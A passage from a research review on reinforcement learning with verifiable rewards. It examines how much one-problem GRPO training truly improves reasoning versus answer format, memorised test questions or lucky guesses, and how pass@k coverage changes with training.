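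A model that explores more will find more good approaches and more bad ones, and it learns the ones that training makes more likely. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied this in their grammar experiment by comparing the shortcuts that appeared under GRPO and under rejection fine-tuning.

GRPO produced many more valid shortcuts than rejection fine-tuning and fewer invalid ones. Rejection fine-tuning also tried many shortcuts, but a large share of them broke the rules of the grammar throughout training. More exploration alone doesn't explain this difference, because it should have produced more shortcuts of both kinds.

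The difference can be traced to GRPO's advantages. Take a group of G rollouts with n successes, and any feature that a rollout may or may not have, such as a particular shortcut. Each success has an advantage of √((G − n)/n) and each failure has −√(n/(G − n)). If the feature appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures, the advantages of all the rollouts that contain it add up to

k₊√((G − n)/n) − k₋√(n/(G − n)) = √(n(G − n)) × (k₊/n − k₋/(G − n))

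The square root on the right is positive in any mixed group, so the sign depends on the bracket, which is the feature's share among the successes minus its share among the failures. GRPO makes a feature more common if this difference is positive and less common if it is negative.

For example, suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The advantages of the rollouts with the shortcut sum to 4 × (2/4 − 3/4) = −1, so GRPO makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to reproduce the four successes token by token, including the shortcut in two of them.

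Rejection fine-tuning and GRPO differ less sharply than this suggests. The shortcut appears in 62.5% of all rollouts but in only 50% of those that rejection fine-tuning keeps, so a model that imitated the kept rollouts perfectly would use it less than before. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods push the model in the same direction. They differ in real training, where rejection fine-tuning repeatedly copies a limited number of rollouts and has no failures to compare them with. It also trains on groups in which every attempt succeeded, including any shortcuts, whereas GRPO ignores those groups. In the grammar experiment, rejection fine-tuning was ahead at first and fell behind only later.

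The same formula shows why chains of attempts and checks would spread. Suppose, using the success rates from the earlier example, that half the rollouts use up to three attempts and succeed 41% of the time, while the other half use one attempt and succeed 20% of the time. The chained rollouts then make up 67% of the successes and 42% of the failures. The difference between these shares is positive, so GRPO makes chaining more common.

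The formula also applies to one-problem training after the model has almost mastered the problem, when a typical mixed group has a single failure. A habit that appears in three of the seven successes gets a total of +1.13 if the failure lacks it and −1.51 if the failure has it. The sign of the total therefore depends on one attempt, which may have failed for an unrelated reason. Over thousands of failures, such accidents should mostly cancel out. But GRPO can't correct a habit that regularly accompanies success without contributing to it, because the formula compares only how often the habit and success occur together.

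An experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a rough test of selection in one-problem training. They kept the wind-pressure problem and the full training objective but changed the reference answer. With 12.8 as the reference answer, MATH500 accuracy reached 74.8%. With 4, a wrong answer that the base model sometimes gives, it reached only 57.0%. With a huge number that the model could never guess, it reached 64.4%, about the same as with the entropy term alone.

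Rewarding a wrong answer did more harm than rewarding nothing, even though all three runs used the same problem and the same encouragement to explore. The model presumably had to learn a faulty calculation to reach 4 reliably, and faulty methods can carry over to other problems as good ones can. This suggests that which attempts are rewarded matters more than how many there are or how much they vary, although each figure comes from a single training run.

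### Entropy collapse and attempts to prevent it

Selection requires varied attempts, but the attempts become less varied as entropy falls during training, especially when there are few training problems. Researchers call a severe fall "entropy collapse". Two methods from 2026 try to keep the attempts varied, though neither team tested its method on a single problem.

Liu and colleagues designed their method, HEAL, for fields where training problems are scarce. They combine 32 problems from the field with 384 everyday commonsense questions, chosen because the model gets them right about half the time and is unsure of many tokens in its answers. They also add a second reward, based on how entropy (the model's uncertainty about the next token) rises and falls over the course of each answer in the scarce field. An answer earns an extra point if this pattern is closer to that of some commonsense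 answer than to that of any other answer in its own field.

A wrong answer with the right entropy pattern therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer without it. The method worked well in physics and programming, although rewarding wrong answers this way looks risky. The scores below are averages over two tests in each field.

| Model | Field | 32 problems | 32 problems with HEAL | 1,000 problems |
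|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Medicine | 41.7% | 44.7% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Physics | 32.3% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Programming | 34.6% | 41.3% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Medicine | 49.2% | 50.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Physics | 42.6% | 47.0% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Programming | 47.4% | 53.4% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Medicine | 44.1% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
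| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Physics | 20.8% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Programming | 31.6% | 34.6% | 33.7% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that HEAL matches or beats training on 1,000 problems. That holds for every model in physics and programming, but only for the smallest one in medicine, where Llama scored 17.5 points lower with HEAL than with the 1,000 problems. This is probably because medical questions depend more on facts, and a model can't produce facts it hasn't learned by varying its attempts. The commonsense questions did little by themselves. They raised Qwen3-4B-Base's programming score by 2.1 points, and the entropy reward added another 4.

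But higher entropy doesn't guarantee different ideas. *Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two solutions may use the quadratic formula and differ only in how many steps they write out, while a third factors the equation into (x − 2)(x − 3) = 0. The differences between the first two can raise token entropy, but only the third uses a different method. This may help explain why Yue and colleagues recovered so little coverage when they raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's.

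Hu and colleagues therefore directly reward the model for using varied methods. A larger language model sorts the eight rollouts for each problem by overall approach, and the training software divides each rollout's advantage by f^α, where f is the number of rollouts with the same approach and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of this adjustment. If six rollouts use the quadratic formula and two factor the equation, then at α = 1 a correct factorisation counts three times as much as a correct use of the quadratic formula. As written, this rule also makes a failed factorisation count three times as much against the model as a failed use of the quadratic formula, which could discourage it from trying rare methods that don't work at first.

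The team measured results by average pass@k over all values of k up to a limit. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests, with a limit of 64, the average was 13.1% before RL, 11.6% after ordinary RL and 16.0% with the new method. The gains elsewhere were smaller. On the maths questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, with a limit of 256, ordinary RL lowered the average from 29.1% to 27.3%. With the new method it was 29.1%, the same as before RL.

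## How much of the one-problem gain is answer format or prior exposure

Training on one problem may teach a model mundane habits that help it on hundreds of others. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model behind the best-known result, often fails to finish its answers, and its pretraining text may have included many of the test questions. If the training only taught the model to finish its answers, or to recall ones it had already seen, the doubled test scores would be weak evidence about reasoning.

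### A reward for any readable answer

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of answer format by changing the reward. In a control run, they trained the model on the same wind-pressure problem but gave full reward for any final answer the checker could read, whether or not it was correct.

| Test | Base model | Format reward | Correct-answer reward | Difference between rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
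| MATH500 | 36.0% | 65.4% | 72.8% | 7.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 6.6 |
| AMC 2023 | 28.1% | 43.8% | 51.6% | 7.8 |
| Minerva Math | 8.1% | 22.1% | 29.8% | 7.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 22.2% | 31.6% | 33.5% | 1.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.6% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 3.3 |
| Average | 17.6% | 29.2% | 35.0% | 5.8 |

The format reward alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two-thirds of the average gain, but only about a quarter of the gain on the harder AIME 2024 questions. The model used the required answer format about equally often after either kind of training, so the remaining 5.8 points of the average gain probably come from something other than format.

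Format accounts for almost as large a share of the gain from ordinary RLVR, about 60%. Training on all 1,209 problems raised the average to 28.7% with the format reward and 35.9% with the correct-answer reward.

### What the base model gets wrong

Format matters so much because the base model often starts repeating text before it gives an answer. About 40% of its MATH500 responses end in repeated text, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Only 60% of its responses contain the typeset box that the prompt requires for the final result.

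The model might have been writing correct answers outside the answer box. To check, Wang and colleagues used a larger model, QwQ-32B, to look for the correct answer anywhere in each response. Before training, QwQ-32B found it in 35.8% of responses, and the usual checker accepted 36.0%. After 60 training steps, the figures were 70.6% and 69.8%. So the base model rarely put correct answers outside the box, and training got it to reach correct answers that it hadn't reached before.

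Finishing every answer could account for roughly 24 of the 37 points gained on MATH500. If all the base model's correct answers were in boxes, about 60% of its boxed answers were correct. At that success rate, finishing every answer would raise its accuracy to about 60%. The true contribution may be smaller, because the model may fail to finish more often on problems it can't solve.

Answer format affects scores more outside mathematics. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared four 7-billion-parameter models before and after ordinary RLVR. On multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, the average gain was 22.5 points with widely used scoring programs, but only 4.0 points with a program that also accepted answers stated in plain text. The base models tended to write something like "The correct answer is B", while the trained models more often put the B in a box. On maths questions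 without answer options, both the base and trained models boxed nearly all the answers they gave, and the effect was close to zero. Lyu didn't test one-problem training, but the gains of 2 to 8 points from that training on the ARC science questions are small enough that the same effect could explain them.

The prompt can also lower a base model's starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with and without the official chat template, the standard text that marks a question as a user's message. Both models did much worse on MATH500 with the template. Most of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from RL only brought it up to the score it had without the template before training.

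### The same problem as a worked example

A worked example in the prompt can show a model how to answer without changing its parameters. Wang and colleagues gave the two Qwen2.5-Math models the wind-pressure problem with a solution the model itself had written, and compared this with the examples the Qwen team supplies for such tests.

| Method | 1.5B model, MATH500 | 1.5B model, six-test average | 7B model, MATH500 | 7B model, six-test average |
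|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 36.0% | 17.6% | 51.0% | 22.4% |
| One official example | 34.6% | 14.2% | 54.0% | 20.6% |
| Four official examples | 49.8% | 18.0% | 59.2% | 21.7% |
| Wind-pressure problem in the prompt | 59.0% | 25.5% | 75.4% | 37.4% |
| RL on the wind-pressure problem | 72.8% | 35.0% | 79.2% | 40.2% |

Putting the example in the prompt gave the 7B model 84% of the average gain from a full RL run, and higher scores than RL on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025. The smaller model got only 45% of the gain this way, 9.5 points less than RL gave.

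It isn't clear why the wind-pressure problem works so much better than the official examples. Perhaps a model continues text more easily when it is in the model's own style. The 7B model could already solve most of the extra problems with a suitable prompt, which supports the surfacing view. However, besides fixing the format, an example may prompt the model to write out its steps more fully.

### An easier problem and wrong answers

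Answer format doesn't seem to explain the whole gain, because if it did, any problem that produced readable answers should work equally well. Training on the cube-root step alone scored 5 points lower on the six-test average than training on the whole wind-pressure problem, and only 1.3 points higher than training on the full set with the format reward.

Format can't easily explain the runs with altered reference answers either. The model did about as well on MATH500 with a reference answer it could never guess as it did with the format reward. It did about 8 points worse when the reference answer was 4, a wrong answer it could learn to produce, even though a model that learns to answer 4 also learns to finish its answers.

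Wang and colleagues also corrupted the reference answers in the full set by changing the numbers at random. With 60% of the answers wrong, the six-test average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2%, which is worse than training on the wind-pressure problem alone. A model will rarely produce a randomly altered answer, so most of the corrupted problems give no reward, and the model learns mainly from the 120 or so problems whose answers are still correct.

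### Rewards at random

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards unrelated to its answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards raised MATH500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

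This is strange because random rewards contain no information. GRPO is as likely to strengthen any given solution as to weaken it, so over many steps the changes should roughly cancel out. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how far an update can move a probability, favours what the model already tends to do. For Qwen, that includes working through maths problems in the style of program code.

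*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, and compares this to methods that improve a model just by making it more confident. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving memorised answers.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

There is good evidence that Qwen models had seen many of the test questions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the beginning of a problem and checked whether they could write the rest. One MATH500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed it word for word, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question.

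The table shows how often each model exactly reproduced the rest of a problem from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's accuracy was only 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen model's release.

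Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that random rewards work on MATH500 because the model had memorised questions from that benchmark.

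If memory also explained the gains from one-problem training, those gains should be concentrated on the tests the model had seen. Wang and colleagues' results don't show this clearly. On Minerva Math, which the Qwen models could hardly ever complete, one-problem training raised accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8%, and 7.7 points of that gain remain after the format control. On AIME 2025, where the model answered each of the 30 questions eight times, the gain was only 2.5 points, or six more correct answers out of 240.

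Wu, Zhang and colleagues ran the completion test on the 7B model, but these scores come from the 1.5B model. The test also detects only word-for-word memory, so it could miss earlier exposure to the same question in different words.

### Familiar tasks without memorised questions

The arithmetic experiment leaves another explanation open. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may be worse at long sums with random numbers than at competition problems, and random rewards may work only on tasks a model is already good at. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Mirage or Method?*. They looked for tasks that a model often solves within several attempts but hasn't memorised the questions for. One was the Operation section of KOR-Bench, a reasoning test that relies as little as possible on prior knowledge. Neither of their models could complete any of its truncated questions.

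| Training on logic puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 60.4% |
| Format reward | 37.2% | 68.8% |
| Random reward | 53.6% | 69.2% |
| Reward for incorrect answers | 60.8% | 70.0% |
| Correct reward, one puzzle | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| Correct reward, full set | 82.4% | 76.0% |

Random and even incorrect rewards improved both models, so these gains don't require memorised questions. On most of the puzzles where the models were weak, the same rewards had no effect or hurt performance, while correct rewards on the full set still helped. There were exceptions, such as random rewards raising Qwen's SynLogic score from 1.5% to 10.2%.

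Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that how well a model already fits the task matters more than contamination. That seems right in general, but both explanations can apply to Qwen on MATH500, because the model is good at the task and has also seen many of the questions.

Training on one puzzle with correct rewards helped Qwen clearly more than random or format rewards did, but it helped Llama no more than random rewards did.

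### Which models learn from very little data

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on eight problems chosen at random from a range of difficulties. They measured the improvement until the training reward levelled off.

| Model trained on eight maths problems | Steps until the reward levelled off | Gain on MATH500 by then (points) |
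|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 |

Llama mastered the training problems fastest but gained least on the test. Its attempts were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety can't explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues used another language model to judge whether the reasoning in each correct answer supported the result. On maths problems, Llama's reasoning supported its answers much less often than Qwen's. They conclude that Llama memorised the answers, while the Qwen models learned methods they could use on other problems.

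The models also differed when the researchers replaced reference answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. On maths and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama got worse once 50% were wrong, and it learned the wrong answers almost as easily as the right ones.

Answer format may again explain some of the difference in MATH500 gains. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained about 30 points from Wang and colleagues' format reward, whereas Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already been through instruction training and had fewer formatting faults to fix.

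A second experiment avoids most of this problem. The researchers trained some copies of the base Llama-3.2-3B model on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned every copy on the same 43,500 maths problems, with either long reasoning traces or just the final solutions, before running RL on eight problems.

Only the copies that had learned from reasoning traces improved substantially. The extra mathematical text increased the improvement, but only when combined with the traces. All the copies had practised writing finished solutions, so format is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The traces also made the model's reasoning support its answers more often. A model that responds poorly to training on a handful of problems can therefore learn to respond well, but it first needs a lot of training in how to reason.

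Model size may also matter. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning on just 29 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 greatly improved the 32B version of Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5B and 7B versions gained little or got worse. That result comes from distillation, and the size limit evidently doesn't carry over directly to RL, since Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve from RL on one problem. Wang and colleagues didn't test any model above 7B.

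### The points that remain

The table below compares one-problem training with the best-scoring control for each model. The controls in the last four rows used the full training set but no correct answers.

| Model and test | One problem | Best control | Points remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, six-test average | 35.0% | 29.2% (format reward) | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six-test average | 40.2% | 37.4% (example in the prompt) | 2.8 |
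| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 65.2% | 57.5% (random reward) | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 69.2% | 60.8% (incorrect reward) | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 30.3% | 31.5% (format reward) | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 69.2% | 70.0% (incorrect reward) | −0.8 |

For the Qwen models, 3 to 8 points of the gain remain, and for Llama none do. The smaller differences could be due to chance, since just saving the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at a higher numerical precision raised its six-test average by 2.0 points. The choice of problem also matters. With two randomly chosen problems, Qwen2.5-7B's lead over random rewards on MATH500 was only 1.2 and 5.5 points.

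The controls also weaken the claim that one problem works as well as a thousand. Beyond the gain from the format reward, the wind-pressure problem added 5.8 points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average and the full set added 7.2. This lowers one problem's share of the full set's gain from 95% to about 80%. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the same adjustment lowers that share from about 80% to 63%.

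## Whether success over many attempts shows what a model can do

Answer format and memorised questions can distort a model's score on one attempt. Scores over many attempts also have weaknesses. The main evidence for the surfacing view is that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get hundreds of attempts per problem. That evidence is weaker if the base models often reach correct answers by luck, or if a trained model can learn to solve new problems while the total number it solves falls.

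### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random from that range would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess every number equally often, but luck could account for some of a base model's coverage.

Yue and colleagues tried to remove the questions most open to guessing. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each of the 30 AIME 2024 questions many times without writing any reasoning, and dropped those it got right only occasionally, in fewer than about 5% of attempts. They kept the questions it usually got right, because it could probably solve those properly. On the 18 remaining questions, the curves for the base and trained models looked much as they had before.

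The solutions they read by hand support this, since the base model had a sound solution for most of the questions it rarely solved. In visual reasoning, both the original and the trained model had a sound solution for seven of eight hard problems. These samples are small, though, and readers who already know that an answer is right may be lenient. For example, they counted the AIME solution that reached 73 through two errors as correct.

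The programming results answer the objection better, because guessing almost never produces a correct program and the base models still caught up. Guessing therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still be a large part of it in mathematics.

### Counting only sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models reach many right answers through bad reasoning. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning the model writes out, are correct. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 10 of 1,000 attempts at a problem, and only 2 of those 10 have sound reasoning. Its pass@100 is 65%, but its CoT-Pass@100 is 19%.

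The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, on five maths tests. There were too many solutions to read, so they used another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, as a judge. It assessed each solution three times, and the team reported results for solutions that passed at least once, at least twice, or all three times.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because its questions appeared after the base model's training data ended, but the two tests have only 60 questions between them. The difference was slight on MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model finds sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model showed no improvement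 on Minerva Math. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because Minerva includes a lot of physics and free-form answers, whereas DAPO's training problems were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

In one example, the base model reached the right answer through a wrong argument. The task was to find the largest number that is less than BD² for every rhombus ABCD whose corners lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrongly assumed that the rhombus must be a square, which would make BD² 960. It also confused a distance with a coordinate, which halved the result to 480, the correct answer. In another solution, about a tetrahedron, the model set up some faulty formulas, claimed to have calculated the values, and gave the correct answer, 104, without showing the calculation. It may have remembered that answer rather than guessed it, since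 the question was public before Qwen2.5 came out.

These results depend heavily on the judge, which has only 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand on some of the hardest problems, and they acknowledge that it makes mistakes. Its instructions are to look for missing steps and arithmetic slips as well as faulty logic, so it may reject a rough solution whose main idea is right. It should certainly reject the solution that reached 73. If base models write rougher solutions than trained models do, part of the gap between them may come from how neatly they write.

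Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO should, on average, favour sound reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for unsound reasoning. With large groups, the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

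where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, sound attempts get about +1.46 on average and unsound ones about −0.36. However, an unsound attempt that happens to reach the right answer still gets +1.69, exactly as much as a sound one that does. This may be why bad reasoning persists. When the team repeated the DAPO training, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

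The proof doesn't settle whether RLVR creates new reasoning. It shows how sound solutions become more common on the training problems, but GRPO needs some sound solutions to start with, and supporters of the surfacing view would expect the same result. The gap on AIME is the evidence against that view.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Judging a model by its written reasoning assumes that the reasoning produced the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They took a version of Qwen2.5-3B already fine-tuned to follow instructions and trained it with rewards for correct answers.

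They first measured how much the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full reasoning. If the answer is just as likely after a few words, the rest of the reasoning made no difference. They also measured whether the reasoning is enough to identify the answer. They deleted any statement of the answer, gave the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini with and without the original question, and checked whether it reached the same answer both times.

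During training, the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On tasks where both ended up very low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as the model trained to reason, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the other tasks, the model trained to reason scored 18 points higher. So on some tasks, the model trained to reason had learned to find the answer without using the reasoning it wrote.

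This makes the stricter measure harder to interpret. A right answer after bad reasoning may be a lucky guess, but the model may also have worked it out internally and then written a poor explanation. This is probably less of a concern on AIME, because competition problems are much harder to solve internally than short puzzles. It also limits the proof by Wen and colleagues, because if the model doesn't need its written reasoning, α and β are nearly equal and GRPO does little to favour sound reasoning over unsound. Yu and colleagues did not compare base and trained models over many attempts, so their results don't directly test the surfacing view.

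### What "can solve" means

With unlimited attempts, a language model could solve any problem that has a written solution, because no text has zero probability. Yue and colleagues concede that even a program choosing tokens at random would eventually succeed. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, such a program would need around 10¹⁰³⁵ attempts, on average, to produce one particular solution of 200 tokens. The claim that a base model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only if it specifies a number of attempts. Yue and colleagues defend 128 and 1,024 as numbers that are feasible to run, which is reasonable, but it makes the limit of a model's ability depend partly on how much computation is feasible.

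The limit also depends on how the software samples. Yue and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each position, stopping once their combined probability reaches 95%. Suppose a solution needs a step that the base model gives a 1% chance, and a more obvious step has the other 99%. The obvious step alone exceeds the 95% cutoff, so the software never samples the other one, and the base model will fail in any number of attempts unless it has another route to a solution. Looser sampling would sometimes include the unusual step, but it would also produce more nonsense. Yue and colleagues found that the base model got worse at temperatures above 1.0, and they chose 0.6 because both models did well at that temperature.

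A model that has failed a problem 256 times may still solve it on rare occasions, since that many failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. Researchers often call such a problem "unsolvable" for the model.

### Gains hidden by larger losses

Even with a fixed number of attempts, total coverage can be misleading because it combines the problems a model gains with those it loses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted gains and losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the roughly 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. They then tracked 976 problems from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, drawing 256 attempts per problem each time.

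Before training, the model solved 711 of these problems at least once and failed the other 265. After two passes, it solved 70 of the 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and failed 152 of the problems it had originally solved, so its total fell from 711 to 597. The total would also be 597 if the model had gained no problems and lost 114, so the total alone can't show whether the model solved any new problems after training.

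Some of these changes are due to chance. If training had changed nothing, gains and losses would be about equal, because a rare success is as likely to turn up in the first test as in the second. But there were four times as many losses as gains, and the model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times before training, so most of the losses are real.

The gains are less certain. Of the 70 early gains, 43 rest on a single success in 256 attempts, and only three have five or more successes. We can use the base model's results to estimate roughly how many gains chance would produce. Doubling its attempts from 128 to 256 raised its score by 3 to 4 points on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. If another 256 attempts added 3 points, the base model would solve about 30 more of the 976 problems without any training. The 70 early gains are well above that, but the 38 at the end are not. The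 team ran the test at six stages of training, and the model solved 68 of the 265 problems at two or more consecutive stages, which is harder to explain by luck.

RLVR therefore probably made some problems solvable within 256 attempts that weren't before, mostly early in training. A rise in the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 1% would be enough to produce most of these gains, so they don't show that the model learned a new kind of reasoning.

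### Training on the problems a model fails

Chen and colleagues blame the losses on overtraining. A problem with one success in eight rollouts has an estimated success rate of 1/8, so the chance of failing it 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. More practice on that problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it can make the model favour a few familiar solutions, which may reduce its chances on other problems. During training, the share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average accuracy on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

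The argument's weak point is that it treats each problem separately. Practice on an easy problem can also help with a harder one, as one-problem training shows. We therefore need an experiment to test whether the help outweighs the harm.

Chen and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on different subsets of the problems. One copy learned only from problems with no correct rollouts out of eight, and others learned only from problems with one, four or eight correct. Standard GRPO would learn nothing from problems where all eight rollouts were wrong or all eight were correct. This training instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the other rollouts for the same problem, so it made the sampled wrong answers less likely and left more probability for everything else. The copy that learned only from failures scored higher than the base model on pass@256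 on the harder tests. Training on problems with more successes tended to lower the score.

The model can solve some of these failed problems if it gets more attempts. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will usually fail all eight rollouts but almost certainly succeed at least once in 256. The improvement may therefore come partly from problems the model could already sometimes solve.

The team turned the idea into a training method called Bayesian Boundary Gating. It gives the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to those with four or more. The table compares it with REINFORCE, a simple RL method that trains on every problem. In the table, a response counts as correct if any of its boxed answers is right.

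| Solved within 256 attempts | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 96.2% | 92.0% | 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva Math | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |

The method prevents the losses but shows little sign of extending what the model can solve. Its only large gain in coverage over the base model is 10 points on AIME 2025, or three questions. It raised accuracy on a single attempt by 2.5 to 12.7 points, so accuracy can improve without reducing coverage. The scores come from single training runs on one model and one training set, and Chen and colleagues say larger models may behave differently.

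This weakens one argument for the surfacing view. A fall in total coverage shows that one way of training lost more than it gained, and another choice of problems might avoid the loss. Supporters can still defend the view, because the gains are few and most of them could be rare successes becoming more common.

### The largest commercial systems

None of these measurements covers the largest commercial systems. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR studies stop at 32 billion parameters because of the computing cost. A more basic obstacle is that commercial developers don't publish their base models, so outside researchers can sample the finished system but can't compare it with its base model.

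So when a commercial system solves a very hard problem, even one that no person had solved, that doesn't show which of the two views is right. The solution may be new to mathematics and still be one that the base model would occasionally have written. To rule out a success rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, someone would need about three million failed attempts by the base model, under the same conditions and tools. They would also need to know how the developer trained the system, because training on solutions from people or other models could have taught it methods that RLVR did not. Outsiders can't run this comparison, though a developer could do so privately.

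## What training changes in the model's answers

Test scores measure how often a model succeeds before and after RLVR, but not what it does differently. To find out, researchers have compared the base and trained models' answers token by token and examined the networks' internals.

The most detailed comparison so far covers 120 questions from the 2022 to 2025 AIME competitions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on a large set of maths problems, which raised its accuracy on these questions from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's. They contained the word "Wait" 5.7 times on average, up from 0.3, and usually began "Alright, I have this problem". Any of these changes could have caused the higher score or been just a side effect, so the team imposed them on the base model one at a time.

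### Borrowing the trained model's choices

The main test uses both models to write a single answer. At each position, both models rank the possible next tokens given the text so far. If they rank the same token first, the software draws a token at random from the base model's probabilities, as usual. Otherwise, it writes the trained model's top-ranked token. Both models then continue from the same text.

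The base and RL-trained models' first-choice tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the RL-trained model's tokens at those positions raised the base model's accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH500, the same method recovered 107% of the gain for this model, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

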